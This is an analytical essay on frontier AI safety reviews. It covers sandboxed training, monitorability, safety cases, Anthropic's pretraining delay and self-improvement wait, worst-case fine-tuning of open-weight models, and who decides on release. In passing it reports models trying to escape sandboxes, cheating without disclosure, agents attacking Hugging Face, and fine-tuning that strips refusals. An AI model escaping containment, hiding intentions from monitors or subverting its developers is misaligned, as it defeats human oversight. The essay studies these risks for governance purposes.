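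1. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, with no live internet access. Because it can't yet rely on the model's alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developer intends), it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet or contact agents that they are supposed to be isolated from, so that staff can find the gaps.
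2. A review then determines whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for the model's abilities and for the access it is about to get.
3. In internal deployment, the model may have wider internet access and be able to read the company's messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, controls around the model, and live monitoring for leaks of data.
4. Another review comes before external deployment, when customers get access.

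An important part of the evidence is the model's monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment.

This arrangement fixes the main gap in the 2025 rule, because a model is now reviewed whenever it is about to get more access, whatever its rating. However, OpenAI writes only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so staff could presumably settle some of them at a lower level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly says that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life.

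### Safety cases for training runs

The first of the three stages includes a long period without a review. A frontier reinforcement learning run can last for weeks, and the model may be much more capable at the end than at the start. To address this, OpenAI requires evidence during the run and wants to organise it into safety cases.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. For a training run, the developer claims that it is safe to keep training this model in this environment, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. If the evidence for one fails, it is clear which part of the argument no longer holds.

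A current assessment at OpenAI shows what the smaller claims might be. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine models in training and internal use, as a complement to its own safety cases. One of them is Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will assess four claims:

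- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Records with no attempts at subversion are reassuring only if monitors would have detected an attempt, so much of the argument depends on the claim about detection. A developer deciding whether to allow internal use for the first time can't yet make the claim about internal use, so an early safety case has to rely on the other three.

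OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on September 29, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should check training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity, and have a monitor that can pause a run automatically. They should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and decide how high that rate can get before they block further progress. Such a limit would be a review trigger inside the training run, and it would address the problem that every other test becomes less reliable as the model recognises testing more often.

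In the same guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behavior at each level of capability. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. The table gives OpenAI's own account of the status of each part.

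| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Safety review between stages | In force |
| Frontier training without live internet access | In force |
| Monitoring of all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations | In force |
| Evidence of aligned behavior throughout training | Required |
| Safety cases | Introduced, but rigour comparable to aviation is an aim |
| A framework that codifies the practices for reinforcement learning | In preparation in September |
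| Outside assessment of models in training and internal use | A first phase, agreed in November |

### Anthropic's delay before pretraining

Anthropic has tried to slow down even earlier, before a model exists. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, which Anthropic will extend if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

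The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic based the delay on whether its own protections were ready, not on a capability milestone. Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the only other option is to forecast the model's abilities. Staff can check the company's current security, but without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell when the company should be satisfied.

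Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a more basic objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining begins. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, and that the company released two new models on November 9. The prospectus makes the announcement look less new, but it also makes the delay easier to believe, because misleading investors is a legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

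### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Amodei also announced a trial rule about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule a small first step (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

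Among several ideas for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that Congress require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Amodei starts from the fact that self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write routine code and make their chips run more efficiently. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let them. A law has to draw a line somewhere between the two, and a waiting period does this without anyone having to classify every use of AI in research.

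The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is fairly good, as a simple calculation shows. During a wait of W days, researchers carry on with the older model. If the new one would have made them r times as fast, the progress they lose, in days, is

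W × (1 − 1/r)

| Speed-up from the new model (r) | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in 60 days | Lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

These speed-ups are invented, and the formula ignores limits such as a shortage of chips. But it suggests that a waiting period slows research only slightly while models are modest assistants and much more as they take over the work, which is when Amodei wants the slowdown.

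The time currently lost is probably near the top of the table. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers believed AI's help was much of the reason. If AI's help explained the whole doubling and three successive models contributed equally, each would have made the work about 1.26 times as fast, and a 14-day wait would lose about three days of progress.

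The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the trial rule is almost worthless. He supposes that a model nobody can stop is six generations away. Even if all progress ceased during every wait, waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that model by only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei responds to calls to stop by saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

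Häggström's calculation counts only the extra time before a catastrophe, but the wait may be more useful as time for a review. By the Frontier Model Forum's estimates, two weeks is enough for automated benchmarks and perhaps a closer study of one danger, but Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment. A 14-day wait could therefore end before a full assessment did, while a 60-day wait would leave time to fix some of what the assessment found. As announced, the 14-day rule also doesn't make the end of the wait depend on the result of a review.

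The exemption for safety work is another weakness. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. Some work is plausibly both. For example, training a model not to cheat on programming tasks makes it safer and also a better programmer.

Some industry critics fear the opposite, that the law would be too strong. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that the regulator would be a single point of failure, since Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could stop it. He adds that companies with large legal teams can shape such rules and keep others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost, relays these remarks. The worry about officials has some merit, because the agency could extend the wait substantially. The worry about competition is weaker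 for this proposal, which would bind only developers with models more capable than the current frontier.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take a middle position. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they warn that slower progress could delay new cures and cheap robotic labor. They recommend preparing now for a possible slowdown, with measures the country would have little reason to regret if the danger proved exaggerated.

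### What early gates cost

An earlier review can prevent more harm, but the developer has less information when deciding whether to proceed.

| Gate before | Evidence available | Main cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Forecasts, and the state of the company's security | Every later stage moves back |
| Further reinforcement learning | Tests of an unfinished model | Chips and researchers wait, though the run can resume from a saved copy |
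| Internal deployment | Tests of a nearly finished model, without a record of everyday use | Staff keep working with an older model |
| Release | Full tests and a record of internal use | Lost sales and perhaps a lost lead |

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). With such standards, a careful company would not fall behind a careless one. Both companies have an interest in making their sacrifices sound large, but the incentive to avoid delay is real. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November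 18, while Anthropic was holding back its next pretraining run.

OpenAI's new monitoring system also adds about 20% to the computation, so a training run that used to take ten weeks would take twelve on the same chips. The extra two weeks are about as long as the August pause, but they would be added to every run of that length.

False alarms do little harm if the developer can resolve them quickly. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. The company was closing a large investment round, and competitors were preparing launches. Amodei held the model back, and after almost a week of tests the team concluded that it was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. The launch was only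 slightly late, but Amodei called the decision painful.

More checks mean more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of stopping a harmless model, a developer that checks such a model 20 times during training has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of stopping the run at least once, assuming independent errors. Staff who go through this often may stop taking alarms seriously. A developer can limit the damage by following each alarm with a fast second test and extending the stop only if that test confirms the alarm.

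The thin evidence available during training is harder to deal with. A model halfway through reinforcement learning may fail a test that it would pass a week later, and testers can't easily tell how much ability the remaining training will add. Further training can also change a model's good behavior. Approval from an early review is therefore valid only for a short time, and the developer has to repeat the review as the run continues.

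For this reason, an early gate should depend mostly on evidence about the environment. Before the new model exists, staff can test whether a sandbox holds, whether an alert reaches someone at night and whether the off switch works. They don't need to know exactly how capable the model will be if they leave a wide margin. But the models used to test the sandbox beforehand are weaker than the one it has to contain. OpenAI's guidelines suggest attacking the sandbox with versions of the new model saved during its training. This makes the test more realistic, but it also means having the most dangerous model available try to escape, so the guidelines call for a safety analysis first.

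## Reviews before model weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer shut the model down or restrict its use. People copy the files to their own computers, and those copies keep working whatever the developer discovers later. Developers have more control before publication. OpenAI can stop a research model within 35 seconds, and a company that sells access to a model can add a filter or withdraw the product. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't reverse the release.

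Most safeguards disappear as well. Filters and monitors are separate programs, so anyone who runs the model can leave them out. The training that teaches a model to refuse comes with the weights, but fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Users sometimes weaken this training by accident when they fine-tune the model on harmless data. Methods that make a model forget dangerous knowledge are fragile too. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid some of the best of these methods.

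Outsiders can also make the model more capable, because anyone who has the weights can use the techniques that improve a model after pretraining. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, kept the base of its GLM-5.2 model for GLM-5.3 and concentrated on post-training, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. By Z.AI's own figures, reproduced in *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, an increase that a review trigger based on the main version number would have missed. Few outsiders could match Z.AI's resources, but the example shows how much ability post-training can add to an existing base.

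A review done before weights are published has to remain valid for as long as anyone uses the weights, not just until the next review, as with a closed model. Reviewers therefore have to judge what a capable outsider could turn the model into.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as it could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests.

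They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. The attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra post-training. To play this part, they used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with little loss of general ability.
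2. For biology, they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. They also had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because this was the skill on which it was furthest behind experts.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that gave away the answers.

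The biology training worked fairly well. The released model scored about zero on a set of long written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline. A reviewer who tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about the danger. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, on one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks and lower on the rest.

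The hacking training raised the model's scores on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model never succeeded in a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but would probably attract attention on a live system. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early.

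According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field even after this training. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one rival open model already scored as well or nearly as well.

The comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because nobody gave the rival models the same malicious training. But the test may have underestimated the worst case, because the training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and the hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues think gpt-oss improved little at hacking partly because it had already had extensive reinforcement learning. A model with less of it might improve more, so other developers can't assume their models would respond the same way.

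The study is also relevant to whether developers can protect a model by filtering its pretraining data. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Tse and colleagues nevertheless consider filtering one of the most durable defences, citing models that resisted malicious fine-tuning much better after developers filtered their data. The two findings are compatible, since a model can learn a lot from half the text. Even thorough filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it finds through a search engine.

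OpenAI gave unusual weight to whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than models people could already download. This "marginal risk" makes sense to measure, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available. But Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases could still add up to a dangerous level. If each new release is 10% more capable than the best existing open model, capability more than doubles after eight releases, even though no single review finds a large increase. They therefore recommend judging absolute danger too, and expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues.

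### Meta's rules for open release

Meta's policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, includes a similar test. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it says it will train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. It tests the safeguards of a closed model against attackers who can only send requests, and those of an open model against attackers who can also retrain it. The same model can therefore get a higher risk rating for open release than for closed. Meta also gives a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that requires an updated risk report.

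For hacking, Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If it solves at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back the planned release until harder tests are complete. This trigger is fairly sensitive because, if all the challenges were equally difficult, a model that succeeded in only 13% of single attempts would reach it (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

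Meta may release a High model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". It is hard to see which safeguards could do that for an open model. The measures Meta lists for hacking include rate limits, identity checks and monitoring for abuse, all of which require Meta to run the service. For biology, Meta gives an illustrative standard of at least 80% safe responses on a refusal test, and 40% when testers try to get around the refusals. Wallace and colleagues removed almost all refusals with a modest amount of training, so a good score on such a test does not justify publishing weights. Until safeguards exist that survive retraining, a High rating should in practice rule out open release.

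### Chinese frameworks and the release of GLM-5.3

Chinese companies make many of the leading open models but were slow to publish safety frameworks. None of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025) listed frameworks for five Western companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.AI or Alibaba Cloud.

Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The laboratory applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 difficult hacking scenarios. Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. It has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning, much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds.

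Many of its procedures assume that the developer controls access to the model. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore wrote a companion for open-weight models, the framework by Tse and colleagues, in November 2026. It recommends lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones but gives no numbers. Developers should weigh the model's abilities after malicious fine-tuning, the people who might misuse it, the settings in which they might use it, and society's ability to cope. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

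- Green: the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously altered versions.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages, gives access only to vetted users, or offers it through its own service while it considers publishing the weights.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

Developers should also retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release, whatever they call the new version.

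The framework has two questionable features. It allows lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, but as the frontier advances, a model can be well below it and still be dangerous. It also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. But someone who runs a downloaded model may have no monitoring, which is how OpenAI caught its agents within 15 minutes when they misbehaved in September.

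Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release, though Z.AI is describing its own conduct. Z.AI announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. It gave selected partners access first, then published the weights on August 28. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

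Z.AI said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, built systems to screen requests and monitor its work, and restricted the most sensitive functions to verified users. Only the training is part of the weights. The licence also requires some large hosting companies to undergo a security review by Z.AI, but it can't stop anyone willing to break the licence.

Two months later, when nobody could withdraw GLM-5.3 anymore, the research institute Epoch AI tested it on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

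A review that considers only misuse would miss the benefits of open weights. Defenders can run an open model on their own systems and adapt it without a company's permission. According to The Standard, Hugging Face said in July that it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's agents.

### Community projects, forks and merges

Volunteers and academics also build open models, usually without a company's safety staff. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, published a multilingual model called BLOOM in 2022. Its members wrote an ethical charter and a licence that forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions. Like Microsoft, BigScience was concerned with how people use a system, but neither its charter nor its licence requires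 a new review when the model becomes more capable.

No community project appears to have published a rule that ties an ethics review to a version number or a capability milestone. Such a rule would be easy to check, because anyone could see whether a public release came with a review. But a contributor who disliked the rule could easily avoid it by "forking" the project (copying it and continuing under another name).

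Several parties could review a modified model, but each has an obvious weakness:

| Possible reviewer | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Knows the base model and how to test it | May not know that the modified version exists |
| Person who modified it | Knows what changed | May lack the money or the motive to test it |
| Hosting platform | Can see uploads and refuse them | Can't control copies that people share elsewhere |
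| Company that deploys it | Knows how people will use it | Sees only its own use |

The person who modified the model is the natural choice to review a fork, since nobody else knows both that it changed and how. Tse and colleagues explain that under European rules, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of its provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But finding out whether its capabilities have changed that much requires testing, and someone who removed the safeguards on purpose is unlikely to do it.

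Merging makes review before publication harder. A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one, often with very little computation, and the result may combine abilities that its parents had only separately. Reviews of the parents don't cover it, and the original developers can't test every combination in advance, since a hundred variants of one model would allow 4,950 pairs. The person who merges the models should therefore review the result, and the hosting platform should run a short automatic check before accepting the upload. Platforms are far from a complete solution, since people often upload modified versions without the original model's restrictions. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications.

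### How long one laboratory's threshold delays access

A closed laboratory can refuse to release a dangerous model, but its decision doesn't bind the developers of open models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

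Suppose a laboratory holds back a model for D months, no other closed laboratory releases an equivalent, and open models are L months behind. If open developers progress independently, the public gets the ability after D months or L months, whichever comes first. If they depend on the closed model, for example by training on its outputs, they can't start catching up until its release, and the open version arrives after D + L months. The table uses Epoch's figure of four months for L.

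| Laboratory holds the model for | Public access begins, if open developers are independent | Open version arrives, if they depend on the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | After 1 month | After 5 months |
| 3 months | After 3 months | After 7 months |
| 6 months | After 4 months | After 10 months |
| 12 months | After 4 months | After 16 months |

The true delay is probably between the figures in the last two columns. A rival closed laboratory could shorten it further by releasing a similar model first. However, the public may wait longer than the table shows, because Epoch's data list models by release date, and a laboratory may have had the ability for months before that.

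The four-month average is also only a rough guide to the lag for any particular danger. In October 2026, Epoch estimated the gap in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. OpenAI released Astra on September 3. If these lags hold, an open model would match Astra's general ability in early January 2027 and its hacking ability in March or early April. The gap also varies between hacking skills. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much worse at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

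Scores for individual models are also uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2, so this comparison alone can't establish that the open model was behind.

Many people also lack the hardware to run a large model when its weights are published. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen, more than ordinary home computers have. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. A well-funded group might therefore be able to use a new capability several months before a hobbyist can.

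A delay of four to seven months is useful if defenders know which capabilities to prepare for. Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Mythos 5 so they can look for flaws before attackers have an equally capable open model. Browser makers could use the time to speed up how they deliver security fixes to users, which would reduce the danger Epoch found in GLM-5.3. Biological defences, such as compulsory checks on DNA orders, would probably take longer because they may require new laws.

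## Who decides, and what obliges the developer to act on the result

Z.AI decided when GLM-5.3 was safe enough to publish, and nobody outside the company had to agree. Most reviews of closed models are also decided internally. Employees weigh the evidence, senior managers decide, and at some companies the board can intervene. A bad result therefore binds the company only if someone else can overrule the managers or penalise the company afterwards.

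### Who decides at three companies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, approve each Risk Report. According to GovAI, the company also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The trust is a group of trustees that Anthropic set up to be independent of its investors. The extra approvals are sensible because a company in a hurry could easily justify going ahead by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

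In other cases, the chief executive and the officer can go ahead whatever the report concludes. Mowshowitz credits this observation to Yoav Tzfati in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and would require all four approvals for any substantial increase in capability.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation. The chief executive can also decide without the group, so its members can't stop a release by withholding their advice. A committee of OpenAI's board can demand information about these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

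In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind gave internal committees, such as its AGI Safety Council, the job of approving the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and it gave no vote to anyone outside Google.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who else has a veto | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety and evaluation staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, when marginal risk plays a major role | Redacted Risk Reports every three to six months, and test results with new models |
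| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | Findings with each frontier release |
| Google DeepMind | Staff and, if needed, outside experts | Internal councils | Nobody named | Results with major models |

Anthropic staff with regular clearance provide a further check, because they can read the unredacted Risk Reports and report suspected violations anonymously. An outside firm also reviews once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The firm would notice a missing signature, but not a wrong conclusion that had all the required signatures.

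### Clauses that relax a duty when a competitor goes ahead

All three companies' policies allow them to depart from their own safeguards. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections, but it must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 clause was looser. The company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

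Anthropic's clause became broader over time. In 2023, according to GovAI, the company would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could loosen them if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then also press the American government to regulate.

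The reasoning behind these clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This is somewhat persuasive for misuse but much weaker for accidents, because if a second company's agents also escape, they harm additional people, however careless the first company was.

The clauses also require a company to judge a competitor's model and safeguards from outside, when companies already have trouble judging their own. If one developer drops its protections, a second may use its clause to lower its own to just above that level, and a third may then go to just above the second's, until the most careless company has largely set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's requirement to announce the change at least lets the public see this happening.

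### What Anthropic promised before February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its policy a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Each capability threshold came with required safeguards. If a model was going to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, removed that language. GovAI compares the two versions in detail, and the table gives the main differences.

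| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release | No required pause, but a Risk Report explains the decision to continue |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at a higher level | Recommended to the whole industry |
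| Automated AI research | A first threshold at the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which required a written case that the risk was acceptable | A single, much higher threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Sabotage by models with access to sensitive assets | No category of its own | A new category |

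Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep at least its Level 3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, and the change did not weaken any of its existing safeguards. The change mostly concerns what Anthropic will do about more capable models.

The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Risk Reports cover public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risk, and they give the company's reasons for going ahead. The roadmap lists safety goals with dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) calls these "public goals" against which the company will grade itself, rather than hard commitments.

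A goal can be easy or hard to meet, depending on how the company words it. By April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, and replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. Mowshowitz lists another goal, for January 1, 2027, of "moving towards" logging all critical AI development and using AI to look for problems in the logs. Anthropic expects that automated AI research could arrive as early as the beginning of 2027, which would leave almost no time between that deadline and its arrival.

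### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

One reason was that the thresholds were ambiguous. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first threshold for automated research. It added that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this doubt, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

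Ambiguity about the thresholds was a real difficulty, but it alone is a weak reason to remove the consequence. Anthropic could have defined the thresholds better or kept handling ambiguous cases with the cannot-rule-out rule it had applied to Claude Opus 4.

Another reason was that when declaring a threshold reached could delay a company's work by months, the people who decide have a motive to interpret the evidence in the company's favor. Anthropic expects reports to be more candid if alarming ones don't trigger an automatic pause. Mowshowitz agrees that this makes honesty more likely, but it also means that an honest report may have no effect. He relays another critic's stronger objection that if a company can't trust itself to measure capabilities accurately when a pause depends on the answer, self-governance has failed. Having an outsider judge whether a threshold was reached would have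 removed much of the bad incentive while keeping the automatic pause.

The main reason was that Anthropic thought stopping alone would be futile or even harmful. The total danger depends on every developer, and Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

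A pause by one of several nearly equal companies would gain little time, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But GovAI points out that a pause would also be a credible signal that the company believes its own warnings, and might persuade governments to act. A company that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies a release is unlikely to have the same effect.

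GovAI first reacted negatively to Anthropic's rewrite but came to a fairly positive view of it. It considers three options for the company once safeguards fell behind. Anthropic could pause and lose ground to competitors. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its model added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the last option because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. It also worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without copying the reports.

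### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also objects that the new policy contains no gate before release and that Anthropic no longer has to maintain the practical ability to pause. The company once had to meet a defined safety level. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic generally judges that argument itself for its own models.

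In Anthropic's defence, the promise had been conditional since 2023, and the condition had been fairly easy to meet since October 2024. The company had also always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had compared if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, an early version that a company tries out and improves. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions. Karnofsky later led the work on version 3.0.

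But few people read a "public commitment" as an early version of a product. GovAI notes that many thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The company probably kept to the letter of its policy, since the text allowed both the exit and the revision. The critics are right about the substance. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected that to happen.

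Anthropic's commitments under its current policy depend on its position relative to competitors. If it has a significant lead, it commits to strong safety arguments. If competitors have better safeguards, it commits to making a considerable effort to match them, provided that the cost is similar. Mowshowitz finds no commitment for the case he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead.

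Since version 3.1, the policy has also stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit. The company did so in November, when it delayed its next pretraining run. This shows that it was still willing to wait after the policy was rewritten, but the delay was voluntary, so the public can't hold the company to it.

### Outside review

Anthropic concedes in version 3.1 that companies should not ultimately judge their own safety arguments. It thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough.

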